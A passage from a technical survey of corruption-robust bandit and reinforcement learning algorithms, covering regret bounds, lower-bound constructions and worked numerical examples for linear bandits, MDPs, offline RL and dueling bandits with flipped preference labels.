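*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* determines the size of this advantage for a fixed set of actions. The best possible regret is of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary and d√T + √d·C against a weak one. The weak adversary's budget C adds up the largest change to any action's reward in each round. With d = 100 and C = 1,000, the corruption term is 100,000 for the strong adversary and 10,000 for the weak one.

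The paper's algorithm achieves both bounds, but the user must specify the kind of adversary in advance. It runs in epochs that double in length. In an epoch of m rounds, it draws each action independently from a fixed distribution over the remaining actions, fits θ by least squares, and then drops actions that look clearly worse than the best.

The distribution is a G-optimal design, which spreads plays across directions so that no action's reward is much harder to estimate than another's. Under this design, one observation can shift another action's estimated reward by up to d/m per unit of corruption, but the average effect is at most √d/m. A strong adversary can wait for the observations with the largest effect, but only the average effect matters for a weak adversary because it can't choose observations this way.

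Drawing actions at random is essential because a weak adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices. The paper proves that every deterministic algorithm, including uncertainty weighting, has worst-case regret of order at least d√T + dC, even against a weak adversary. As of 2024, it was unknown whether the corruption term against a weak adversary could be lower than dC when the available actions change from round to round.

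The same theory covers linear models that are slightly wrong. If the true rewards deviate from the linear formula by up to 0.001, the deviation can be treated as corruption with C = 0.001T. For d = 25 and a million rounds, the extra regret is about 5,000. If the deviation is smaller for better actions, so that each action's deviation is at most a fraction of order 1/√d of its gap to the best action, a specialised algorithm keeps regret at order d√T. If the fraction exceeds this threshold by more than a logarithmic factor, sublinear regret is impossible in the worst case.

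### An unknown budget and a weak adversary

All these algorithms take C as an input. Wei and colleagues remove this requirement for weak adversaries with a method that also covers corrupted transitions in multi-step problems. It runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each with a different assumed value of C, and picks one at random each round. With a million rounds, the assumed values start near √T, or 1,000.

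| Copy's assumed budget | Probability of choosing | Corruption the copy must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 1/2 | about 512 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | about 512 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | about 512 |

Further copies follow the same pattern. A copy that rarely plays receives little of the corruption, as in the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, so every copy can use roughly the same protection.

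Suppose the true budget is 3,000. The copy that assumed 1,024 may receive about 1,500 units of corruption and fail. The copy that assumed 4,096 receives about 375 and works as intended. To compare the two, the learner divides each copy's total reward by its probability of playing. If the less cautious copy has fallen behind by more than its regret bound and chance can explain, its assumption must be wrong, so the learner discards it and restarts with the next budget as the lowest.

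If the test never triggers, every copy earns nearly as much as one whose assumption is correct, so the regret is small. The number of restarts is at most logarithmic in T. For a fixed set of actions, the regret is of order d√T + √d·C, with an extra factor of log T. When the set of actions changes, He and colleagues use their own algorithm for the copies and get regret of order d√T + dC.

### An unknown budget and a strong adversary

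Random choice among copies gives much less protection against an adversary who sees the action first, and no other method can fully make up for the loss. Bogunovic and colleagues proved an impossibility result for two actions, which He and colleagues extend to d features. If an algorithm guarantees regret R on clean data, a corruption budget of order R/d is enough to force linear regret. Their proof uses two worlds, illustrated here with d = 11 unrelated actions, T = 1,000,000 rounds and R = d√T = 11,000.

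1. In the clean world, action 1 has reward 1/4 and the other ten have 1/8. Each wrong choice costs 1/8, so the learner makes at most 88,000 of them on average. At least one of the ten worse actions, say action 2, gets at most 8,800 plays on average. With probability at least one half, it gets at most 17,600.
2. In the corrupted world, action 2 really has reward 3/8 and is the best. The adversary lowers its observed reward to 1/8 on each of the first 17,600 plays, at a total cost of 4,400.
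3. The two worlds look identical until the adversary's budget runs out. With probability at least one half, the learner never gets that far. It then loses at least 1/8 in each of the other 982,400 rounds, or about 123,000 in total.

The budget of 4,400 is about 4.4√T, while the loss grows in proportion to T. A learner with near-optimal regret on clean data therefore cannot also guarantee sublinear regret once C reaches a constant multiple of √T. To detect the corruption, it would have to play apparently bad actions more often, which would raise its regret when there is no adversary.

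The designer has to choose a tolerance threshold C̄, which He et al. use in their algorithm in place of the unknown corruption budget C. The regret is of order d√T + dC̄ if C is at most C̄, and there is no useful guarantee otherwise. Here are some choices of C̄ for d = 10 and a million rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Threshold C̄ | Share of rounds an adversary can falsify by one unit | Regret bound up to the threshold |
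|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 110,000 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 510,000 |

A threshold of √T, here 1,000, at most doubles the bound, so there is little reason to go lower. Higher thresholds can raise the bound much further. A platform that wants to tolerate false clicks on 1% of its views gets a bound of 110,000 even in a year without any fraud, because the algorithm gives low weight to honest observations too. This trade-off is the best possible up to constants and logarithms, because an algorithm with clean regret R can tolerate a budget of at most order R/d.

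Bogunovic and colleagues offer an alternative, an elimination algorithm whose guarantee weakens gradually as C grows. When C is unknown, its bound has an extra term of order C² compared with the bound for a known budget. Over a million rounds, this term is about 10,000 at C = 100 but a million at C = 1,000, so the guarantee also stops being useful when C is around √T. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) describes a successful attack on this algorithm that changes the rewards by a total of about T^(4/5), or 63,000 over a million rounds.

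The limit disappears when contexts vary so much that even a greedy learner, which always plays the action with the highest estimated reward, keeps collecting information about all d coefficients. Bogunovic and colleagues study this case. The greedy learner's regret is of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, where λ₀ measures how varied the contexts are, and it does not need to know C. With d = 10, C = 2,000 and λ₀ = 0.1, this is about 52,000. The two-world proof does not apply because it relies on an action that the learner hardly ever tries.

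### Coefficients that change every round

In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary may choose new coefficients θ in every round, and the learner competes with the best fixed action. Corruption is still a separate problem in this setting, because it need not be linear in the features and a strong adversary can make it depend on the action played.

For a strong adversary with a known budget, the best bound in 2024 was √(d³T) + dC, from *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*. In October 2026, Di and Gu lowered it to d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and a million rounds, the first term falls from 1,000,000, which is trivial over that many rounds, to 100,000.

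The obstacle was importance weighting, which divides each reward by the action's probability and so lets a strong adversary save its budget for rare actions. Di and Gu instead give each action i a radius r(i), which limits how far corruption can move that action's estimate. Their algorithm divides each observation by the radius of the action played, then adjusts the estimates so that they remain correct on average. Changing a reward by c then shifts the estimate for action i by at most 3|c|·r(i), whichever action the learner played.

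The radius of a rare action can still be large, but the radii never shrink, so the total damage to action i is at most 3C times its final radius. The algorithm gives each action a bonus proportional to its radius and large enough to cancel this damage and the random error. The bonuses add regret mainly when the radii grow, and the algorithm chooses the radii so that this added regret is of order dC, apart from the clean term and logarithms.

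For K actions, the bound is √(dT log K) + dC. Di and Gu replace a continuous range of actions with a fine grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same bound.

### Beyond linear rewards

When the reward can be a more general function of the features, corruption often increases regret more. For a broad class of such problems, Wei and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √((1 + C)T), where C multiplies T instead of being added as a separate term. With C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this is about 32,000, while √T + C is 2,000.

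The square root arises when a learner relies on a general regression routine. If an adversary falsifies C rewards, the average squared error of the fitted function can rise by about C/T. A typical prediction is then wrong by √(C/T), which adds up to √(CT) over T rounds. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, give a recent regression-based method of this kind that handles large action sets with about log T calls to the routine. Their analysis extends to corrupted rewards. The main version assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which uncertainty weighting for linear rewards does not require. Di and Gu note that Ye and colleagues extended uncertainty weighting to nonlinear functions in 2023.

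## Multi-step decisions with corrupted rewards

In a bandit, a false reward distorts the estimate for the action taken and perhaps for actions with similar features. In an MDP, it also distorts the estimates for earlier actions that lead to the state where it occurred. The learner can then choose wrongly even in states where every observed reward is correct.

### How errors spread

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

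Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

The sum covers all possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′.

Suppose a learner chooses between two drugs at a patient's first visit. Drug A leads to condition X and drug B to condition Y, and neither gives an immediate reward. At the second visit, the best treatment gives a reward of 0.7 in condition X and 0.5 in condition Y. If an adversary makes the 0.7 look like 0.3, the estimated value of drug A also falls to 0.3. The learner then prescribes drug B at the first visit, even though the adversary corrupted only rewards from the second.

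An adversary who can alter transitions can lower a treatment's estimated value without changing any rewards. For example, if the adversary moves half of the patients who take drug A into a condition where no treatment works, the drug's estimated value falls from 0.7 to 0.35. When rewards are at most 1 per step, one false reward changes an average over n observations by at most 1/n, but one false transition can change it by up to H/n, where H is the number of steps in an episode, because it can replace the rest of a good episode with a worthless one.

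If transitions can change arbitrarily in every episode, no algorithm can learn well when episodes are long. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, cite a lower bound on regret by Tian and colleagues. For T episodes of H steps each, the bound is of order √(2^H · T) or T, whichever is smaller. With 20 steps and a million episodes, the smaller is T. Useful bounds for long episodes therefore need some limit on how far the adversary can change the transitions.

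### From C√T to √T + C

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the first sublinear regret bound for a learner that sees only its own path through an MDP with partly corrupted transitions. They had to change the layered bandit algorithm in two ways.

The bandit version tries all remaining actions equally often, which can take exponentially many episodes in an MDP. If a reward requires the right choice among four actions at each of ten steps, random play reaches it about once in a million episodes. In the MDP version, each layer therefore plays the action with the highest plausible value among those that the slower layers have not ruled out.

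The other difficulty is that a slow layer may never visit the states to which a misled fast layer keeps returning, so it cannot correct the fast layer's mistakes there. The algorithm solves this by sometimes switching to a slower layer mid-episode, so that the slower layer continues from a state the faster one has reached.

The resulting regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C², omitting factors that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the C√T term. They treat each policy as one action in the bandit algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, which never permanently drops an action. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies. Their algorithm evaluates all of them from shared data instead of trying each one, but it still requires an impractical amount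 of computation.

Chen and colleagues also measure the corruption of rewards, Cᵣ, and of transitions, Cₚ, separately. Against a weak adversary, their corruption term is (1 + Cₚ)(Cₚ + Cᵣ). This equals Cᵣ when the transitions are clean, so it grows quadratically only if transitions are corrupted. Against a strong adversary, the term is (Cₚ + Cᵣ)², which is quadratic in Cᵣ even when the transitions are clean.

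Wei and colleagues then proved a bound of √T + C against a weak adversary who corrupts both rewards and transitions. Their algorithm doesn't require C as an input. The table compares the three bounds for a million episodes.

| Source | Regret bound | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 11,000 | over 1,000,000 |
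| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 |

If an episode's total reward is at most 1, no learner can lose more than 1,000,000, so the two older bounds guarantee nothing at C = 10,000.

As in bandits, a loss that grows in proportion to C is unavoidable. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (Wu et al., 2021) proves a lower bound that matches √T + C. The loss can also grow with the size of the problem. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) constructs an MDP in which each step of the episode is a separate bandit problem with d actions. At each step, the adversary can hide the best action for about dC/2 visits.

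### An algorithm with regret √T + C

Wei and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm that takes C as an input. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, they use a robust version of UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Lykouris and colleagues had described, and C is the number of corrupted episodes. Each episode has four steps.

1. For every state and action, count the earlier visits, n. Compute the average observed reward and the share of visits that led to each next state.
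2. Start at the last step of the episode and work backwards. Estimate Q(s, a) as the average reward, plus the estimated value of the next state, plus a bonus of about H√((log T)/n) + CH²/n. Cap the result at H.
3. Play the action with the highest estimate in each state.
4. Add the new observations to the counts and averages.

The term H√((log T)/n) accounts for chance, and CH²/n accounts for corruption. The C corrupted episodes contain at most CH corrupted steps, and each shifts the estimate for its state and action by at most about H/n. With high probability, the estimates therefore never fall below the true values, and the learner's regret is at most the sum of the bonuses for the states and actions it visits, up to a constant.

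For one state and action, the corruption part of the bonus adds up to CH² · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), or about CH² log T over the whole run. Adding this up over S states and K actions gives a regret of order

√(SKT) + S²K + SKC,

without the factors of H and log T. For 10 states, 4 actions, a million episodes and C = 100, this is 6,300 + 400 + 4,000, or about 10,700.

A designer who does not know C can assume a value of √(T/(SK)), about 158 in this example, without weakening the guarantee much, because the corruption term is then at most √(SKT). To tolerate more corruption when its limit is unknown, Wei and colleagues run copies of the algorithm with different assumed budgets, as in linear bandits.

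They also improve the bound when the best policy beats every other policy by at least Δ. The learner runs the copies for a while, then picks as its candidate the policy that the least cautious copy used most often. It then mostly plays the candidate, but sometimes runs a robust algorithm that must choose other policies. If those policies are not clearly worse, the learner starts again with a higher assumed budget. The regret is of order 1/Δ + C or √T + C, whichever is smaller. With Δ = 0.01 and C = 100, the bound falls from about 1,100 to 200.

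Wei and colleagues study linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Their computationally efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T), or about 10,000 for C = 100 and a million episodes. They reach √T + C, about 1,100 in the same case, only with an algorithm that takes too much computation to use.

### Comparing with the clean or the corrupted model

Wei and colleagues bound clean regret, which compares the learner with the best policy in the clean MDP. Jin and colleagues measure regret under the corrupted rewards and transitions, comparing the learner with the best fixed policy under the same corruption. Their bound is of order √T + Cₚ, with no term for corrupted rewards. The two kinds of regret differ by at most order Cₚ + Cᵣ, so their bound implies a clean regret bound of order √T + Cₚ + Cᵣ.

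False transitions are a particular problem for Jin and colleagues' learner, which divides each observed loss by the highest plausible probability of reaching the state and action where the loss occurred. If the adversary changes the transitions, the true probability can be very different from the one the learner used, and the loss estimates for rarely visited states can be far off.

A bonus proportional to each episode's corruption would correct for this, but the learner does not know when the corruption occurs. Jin and colleagues therefore group visit probabilities into ranges, such as ½ to 1 and ¼ to ½. A state gets a large bonus in the first Cₚ/(2H) episodes in which its probability falls within a given range, and none after that. The bonuses may come in the wrong episodes, but their total is large enough. This method requires a value for Cₚ. Another of their methods, based on running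 several copies of the algorithm, does not.

A total budget is a poor description of a system with one permanently weak point, such as a vulnerable router in a network. If the adversary controls a single step of every episode, Cₚ grows in proportion to T and the bound guarantees nothing. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, let the transitions at m fixed steps be arbitrary, and assume that the transition probabilities at all other steps never change. If the m steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, its regret is of order

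H · √(T(SK)^(m+1)).

With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this regret bound is 400,000 for one adversarial step, 2.5 million for two, and more than the maximum possible regret of 10 million for three. Regret is again measured against the best policy under the transitions and losses that actually occur. A learner that does not know which steps are adversarial can still get sublinear regret, but it grows like T^(2/3).

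### Policy optimisation with corrupted losses

Policy optimisation algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In an MDP with finitely many states, this amounts to running a bandit algorithm in each state, where each action's loss is the estimated total loss over the rest of the episode. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, June 2026) analyses such an algorithm when an adversary corrupts the losses. The learner does not know the transitions, but the adversary does not corrupt them.

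Before corruption, the losses in each episode come independently from one fixed distribution. The adversary can choose its changes using everything that happened in earlier episodes. For each step of an episode, Li and colleagues take the largest change to the loss of any state and action. C is the expected sum of these changes over all steps and episodes, so it lies between 0 and HT. If the learner sees only the losses along its own path, its regret is of order

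U + √(UC), where U = H²S⁴K(log T)²/Δ,

plus a smaller term that does not depend on C. U is the leading term of the bound on clean data. Δ here is the smallest amount the learner loses by taking one wrong action and then following the best policy, which must be unique.

The bound is for observed regret, and converting it to clean regret adds a term of order C. For 3 states, 2 actions, 2 steps and Δ = 0.5, U is about 1,300 without the logarithms, and the regret bound is about 4,900 when C = 10,000. Over a million episodes, (log T)² is about 190, which raises U to about 250,000, while the largest possible loss is 2,000,000.

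The √(UC) term comes from an argument like the one for Tsallis-INF, in which corruption can hide only a limited part of the learner's losses. Jin and colleagues had already proved a bound with a similar term, of order U + √(UCᵣ) + Cₚ, though with a different U. Their bound also covers false transitions, but it requires the learner to know Cₚ.

Li and colleagues add a better guarantee for losses that are not random at all. The same algorithm has smaller regret if the losses are low or change little from episode to episode, except for the regret from learning the transitions. That part can be of order H√(SKT) even if the losses never change.

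### Robust Q-learning

Q-learning estimates Q-values from one long run without building a model of the transitions. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state and action part of the way towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A single huge false reward can therefore ruin an estimate. Maity and Mitra's September 2025 algorithm replaces the latest reward with a robust average of all rewards seen so far for that state and action. Each time step goes as follows.

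1. Add the observed reward to the list for the current state and action.
2. Compute the trimmed mean of the list, which ignores extreme values.
3. Replace this mean with 0 if it lies outside a plausible range, or if the run is still too short for a reliable estimate. The range narrows as data accumulate.
4. With r̄ as the result and s′ as the next state, set Q(s, a) to (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r̄ + γ · V(s′)], where α is the step size and γ the discount factor.

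Step 3 is necessary because a trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, and a rare failure could otherwise cause an error of any size.

If each reward is false with probability ε, Maity and Mitra prove that the largest error in any Q-value is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

σ / (λ^(3/2) · (1 − γ)^(5/2) · √T) + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)).

Here σ bounds both the size of the mean rewards and their standard deviations, and λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. The term with √T matches known rates for Q-learning on clean data. The other term grows with √ε, so cutting corruption from 1% to 0.01% reduces it only by a factor of 10.

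This part matches their lower bound, σ√ε/(1 − γ), in ε and γ. But the lower bound does not contain λ, which is at most 0.025 when there are 40 state-action pairs. For σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is about 1 and the upper bound about 40, while the Q-values themselves lie between −10 and 10. To bring the upper bound down to 1, ε would have to be about 0.000006. The algorithm may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

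The square root arises because Maity and Mitra assume only that the rewards have a finite variance. An uncorrupted reward can then occasionally be very large, and the learner can't distinguish it from a corrupted one.

The algorithm needs an upper limit on ε. It does not need σ, because the plausible range can grow slowly with time until it is wide enough. Successive states in a run depend on one another, so another version uses only every τ-th observation, where τ reflects how quickly the dependence on past states fades. Using fewer observations multiplies the √T part of the error by √τ. Maity and Mitra leave false transitions to future work.

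### The error floor in a fixed dataset

In many applications, such as medicine, experimenting with a half-trained policy is too dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from existing records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary read all N records and replace up to εN of them. The learner's error is how much less reward per episode its policy collects than the best policy does.

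They prove that this error can be of order dHε however large the dataset is, where d is the number of features in a linear MDP. With S unrelated states and K unrelated actions, d = SK. For example, with 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.001, d is 40 and the error can be of order 0.04H, even with a million records.

1. There are 40 combinations of state and action, so the rarest one appears in at most 25,000 records.
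2. The adversary can alter 1,000 records. If it spends them all on this combination, it falsifies at least 4% of the combination's rewards and can shift their average by 0.04.
3. Suppose the observed average is 0.52 and another action has a reward of 0.50. The true mean may be 0.52 or 0.48, and the data are the same in both cases.
4. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.02 per step in one of the two cases. If the choice comes up at each of 10 steps, it loses 0.2 per episode.

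With 100 million records, the adversary could alter 100,000, which is again 4% of the rarest combination's records. The floor therefore stays the same, as in a corrupt reward MDP, where revisiting a state brings no new information.

Doubling the number of steps doubles both the floor and the highest possible reward, so the floor is of order dε as a share of that reward. If d reaches 1/ε (1,000 features at ε = 0.001), the adversary can falsify every record of the rarest combination. Zhang and colleagues contrast the floor's growth with d with robust estimation of a single average, where the error does not have to grow with the dimension. An MDP requires many separate estimates, and the adversary can concentrate on one of them. The floor also applies if the adversary alters only rewards, and even if the learner decides in advance how often each combination appears in the data.

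### Why coverage matters

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues works backwards through the episode.

1. Split the data at random into H parts, one for each step.
2. For the last step, fit the rewards as a linear function of the features, using a regression method that tolerates false records.
3. If the data cover some situations poorly, subtract a penalty from the estimates, with larger penalties for rarer situations.
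4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state. Add the resulting values to the rewards of the previous step, and repeat the procedure there.

If the data contain information about every direction in feature space (full coverage), the algorithm needs no penalty and does not have to know ε. In the best case, its error falls towards a floor of order H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². In the 10-step example, the guaranteed floor is 40, more than the highest possible reward of 10. The floor is linear in ε because this analysis assumes that extreme honest rewards are very unlikely.

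Full coverage is rare in practice, since doctors do not prescribe every drug to every kind of patient. The penalty lets the algorithm compete with any policy whose typical situations appear in the data. For unrelated states and actions, Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by a ratio, the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than that pair appears in the data. The remaining error grows with the square root of ε times this ratio.

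In this case, the learner must know ε or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove this using a problem with two actions. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records show action 1, always with a reward of 1, and the rest show action 2, with an average reward of 0.5. Action 1 is better if the data are clean, but if an adversary has altered 1% of the records, its true reward may be 0. A learner that finds the best policy on clean data must choose action 1, so it loses 0.5 per round in the corrupted case. A learner that knows ε could be 0.01 would choose action 2, because all the evidence for action 1 might be false.

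An online learner can avoid this dilemma by trying both actions equally often. An adversary that falsifies 1,000 of 100,000 rewards can then shift either action's average reward by at most 0.02. Offline, the records are fixed, and an adversary can exploit any action that rarely appears in them.

Ye and colleagues (2023) later extended these results beyond linear models in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, adapting uncertainty weighting from online learning. Each weight depends only on earlier observations in the online setting, but on all the other weights in a fixed dataset, so the algorithm recomputes the weights until they are consistent.

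Ye and colleagues measure corruption by its total amount C over N episodes. In linear MDPs with d features and good coverage, corruption adds an error of order dC/N, which matches the known lower bound. With d = 40, C = 1,000 and a million episodes, this error is about 0.04. More data reduce it only if C grows more slowly than N. The factor d is a serious limitation for models with thousands of features. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) studies problems in which only a few features matter.

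## Learning online from comparisons when labels are flipped

In a dueling bandit, the learner gets one preference label per round, which carries less information than a numerical reward. The learner can also lose more, because regret includes the shortfall of both options it shows. If the adversary changes only the labels the learner sees, the corruption budget C is the number of flipped labels.

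### A few unrelated options

With K unrelated options, researchers often assume no rewards, only that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others in more than half of comparisons. Another option's gap is the probability that the winner beats it, minus ½. The other options may beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) points out that comparing two of them then adds regret without revealing anything about the winner.

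Their algorithm keeps a provisional winner and compares it in each round with a randomly drawn challenger. Challengers with small estimated gaps come up more often, but none ever drops out, as in the bandit algorithm of Gupta and colleagues. A challenger that is ahead in its direct comparisons with the provisional winner takes its place. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

K²C/Δ + Σ K²/Δ(a)² + Σ (log T)/Δ(a),

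where Δ is the smallest gap. The learner does not need to know C.

The adversary here is weak. In each round, it sees how every possible comparison would turn out and can reverse any of them, but it must do so before the learner draws a pair. C counts all reversed comparisons that involve the true winner, even those the learner never sees, so one round can use as many as K − 1 units of budget. C excludes reversed comparisons between two inferior options because they do not affect the bound.

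*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) reduced the corruption term to 2C with a simpler method. The method runs two copies of Tsallis-INF, one to choose each option in a comparison. A copy's loss is 1 if its option loses and 0 if it wins. The other copy's choices keep changing, so these losses do not follow a fixed distribution even on clean data. Tsallis-INF can handle this because it needs no assumptions about how losses arise.

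For ten options with gaps of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bound of Saha and Gaillard is about 8,100 including constants, of which 2,000 comes from corruption. The K²C/Δ term in the older bound is 1,000,000, more than a learner could lose by showing two inferior options in every round. However, the older bound holds with high probability, while the newer one limits only the average over runs.

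Regret must grow at least linearly in C. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with two options, one of which wins 60% of comparisons. An adversary can make it appear to win only 40% by flipping a third of its wins. A budget of 1,000 flips lasts for about 5,000 rounds, during which the labels look exactly as they would if the other option were better. Each round adds a total of 0.2 to the learner's regret across these two cases, so regret is at least 500 in one of them.

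A strong adversary, who sees the pair before deciding whether to flip the label, can do more damage with fewer flips. In *Dueling Bandit*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attack a standard algorithm called RUCB. Their adversary picks a target option and intervenes only when the learner compares it with another option, replacing the label with a biased coin toss that favors the target. It doesn't need to know people's real preferences. With K options and T rounds, about K log T flips are enough to make RUCB choose the target in all but about K² log T of its selections. For ten options and a million rounds, that is about 140 flips and 1,400 other selections, ignoring constants.

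Lyu and colleagues also give a defence that widens RUCB's confidence intervals according to an upper bound on C. For a fixed number of options with fixed gaps, the regret is then of order log T + C√(log T).

### Many options described by features

A chatbot can give far too many answers to compare each pair separately. Di and colleagues therefore assume that rewards depend linearly on d known features, with unknown coefficients θ. They consider a strong adversary that sees both the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label.

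For a pair of options, let z be the difference between their features, so the difference in reward is θ·z. The learner computes the uncertainty u(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) as it does for linear rewards, except that each label with weight w adds κ·w·zzᵀ to V. Each round has four steps.

1. Estimate θ by weighted maximum likelihood. This means finding the coefficients that make the labels so far most probable, with each label counted according to its weight and a small penalty λ on large coefficients. The estimate solves λθ + Σ w(σ(θ·z) − label)z = 0, where a label is 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 otherwise.
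2. For each possible pair, add up the two estimated rewards and a bonus of β·u(z). Show the pair with the highest total.
3. Receive the label, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. Give the label the weight min(1, α/u(z)), with α of order √d/(C√κ).

Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The total for showing the first answer twice is 2.0, with no bonus because comparing an answer with itself is uninformative. If the bonus for comparing the first two answers is 0.3, their total is 2.2 and the learner shows them. Once that bonus falls below 0.1, the learner shows the first answer twice instead, which causes no regret if that answer is really the best.

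The confidence radius β sets the size of the bonus. It has to cover three sources of error:

β = √λ·B + αC + √((d log T)/κ), up to constants inside the logarithm.

The first part covers the effect of the penalty, where B is an upper limit on the length of θ. The second covers the flips, each of which contributes at most α because of the weights, as in linear bandits, and the third covers chance. With the chosen α, the flips contribute √(d/κ), no more than chance does, so the radius does not grow with C.

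The learner needs both options to be good, but a label tells it only about the difference between them. The rule for choosing pairs makes up for this. If the learner shows options a and b, this pair has at least as high a total as a with the best option, and as b with the best option. Adding these two inequalities shows that the regret in the round is at most 2β·u(z). The learner can therefore lose a lot only when the comparison is informative. Adding up the uncertainties, as for linear rewards, gives

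regret ≤ order of (d√T + dC)/κ.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. For the corruption term, they adapt the argument of Bogunovic and colleagues for linear rewards. They use d unrelated options, one with a reward of ¼ and the others with a reward of 0. Whenever the good option is in the pair, the adversary replaces the label with a fair coin toss, so all the options look equal until the good one has appeared C times.

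If d = 100, C = 1,000 and the good option is random, the learner loses at least 12,250 in the first 25,000 rounds with probability at least one half.

To include κ, the argument divides the rewards by κ and multiplies the slope of the link function by κ. The label probabilities stay the same, so the learner behaves as before, but its regret is divided by κ.

### How many flips a learner can withstand

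Both terms of the bound contain the factor d/κ, so the ratio of the corruption term to the clean term is C/√T. With a million labels, the bound stays within a factor of two of its clean value for up to about 1,000 flips.

| Labels | Flips that double the bound | Share of labels | Corruption term relative to clean term if 1% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
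| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

As the dataset grows, the bound keeps the rate it has without flips only if the share of flipped labels shrinks. If the adversary flips a constant share ε of the labels, the bound grows linearly in T, on the order of dε/κ per round.

A learner that does not know C can assume a value of √T, with the same trade-off as for linear rewards. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) describes a similar trade-off for options that vary continuously, such as prices. The method it analyses compares the current choice with one at a distance of order T^(−a), where a is at most ¼. A smaller a puts the two choices further apart, which makes the method more robust to an unknown number of flips. But on some problems the method's regret is at least of order T^(1−a) even if every label is honest. Over a million rounds, T^(1−a) is about 32,000 for a = ¼ and 250,000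 for a = 0.1.

### What a flat link function costs

When the features of each option form a vector of length at most 1, rewards lie between −B and B, and two options can differ by up to 2B. For the Bradley–Terry model, the smallest slope is then

κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

This is about 1/57 for B = 2 and 1/22,000 for B = 5. At B = 2, each flip adds at most on the order of 57d to the regret bound, compared with d for each unit of corruption in a linear bandit with numerical rewards.

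Flipped labels cause larger errors where the link function is flat, because a small change in the share of wins there implies a large change in reward. If two options differ in reward by 4, the better one wins 98.2% of honest comparisons. An adversary who flips 1% of the labels can lower this to 97.2%, which corresponds to a difference of about 3.55, an error of 0.45. For two equally good options, the same share of flips lowers 50% to 49% and causes an error of 0.04. With numerical rewards, changing 1% of them by one unit would shift the average by 0.01.

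The guarantee is therefore useful only when very few labels are flipped. With d = 10 and B = 2, the regret in any round is at most 8, and the corruption term reaches that level when the adversary flips about 1.4% of the labels.

It is less clear that flips must cause this much loss. The lower bound gets its factor of 1/κ by using larger rewards. At κ = 1/57, the good option's reward exceeds the others by about 14, far more than B = 2 allows. The bound therefore does not prove that a learner must lose 57 times as much per flip when rewards stay between −2 and 2 and people follow the Bradley–Terry model.

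For this model, Di and colleagues have a refined method that removes κ from the leading term. As the learner improves, it mostly compares options that are both nearly the best. Their rewards hardly differ, so the slope is close to ¼, and using κ for every comparison greatly understates how much the labels reveal. The refined method calculates the largest plausible reward difference for each pair it shows, and uses the slope at that difference in the matrix that measures uncertainty. Its regret is of order

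d·B^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The corruption term still contains κ because a strong adversary can save its flips for the comparisons in which the options differ most and the slope is near κ, however rare they become. The last term does not depend on T and accounts for the early rounds, when the learner still shows options that are far from the best.

This last term can be large, about 1.3 million for d = 10 and B = 2. Without corruption, the refined bound is about 1.4 million for a million labels, compared with 570,000 for the general method. If constants are ignored, the refined bound becomes smaller only after about six million labels. At 100 million labels, it is 1.6 million, compared with 5.7 million for the general method.

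### Comparisons of whole episodes

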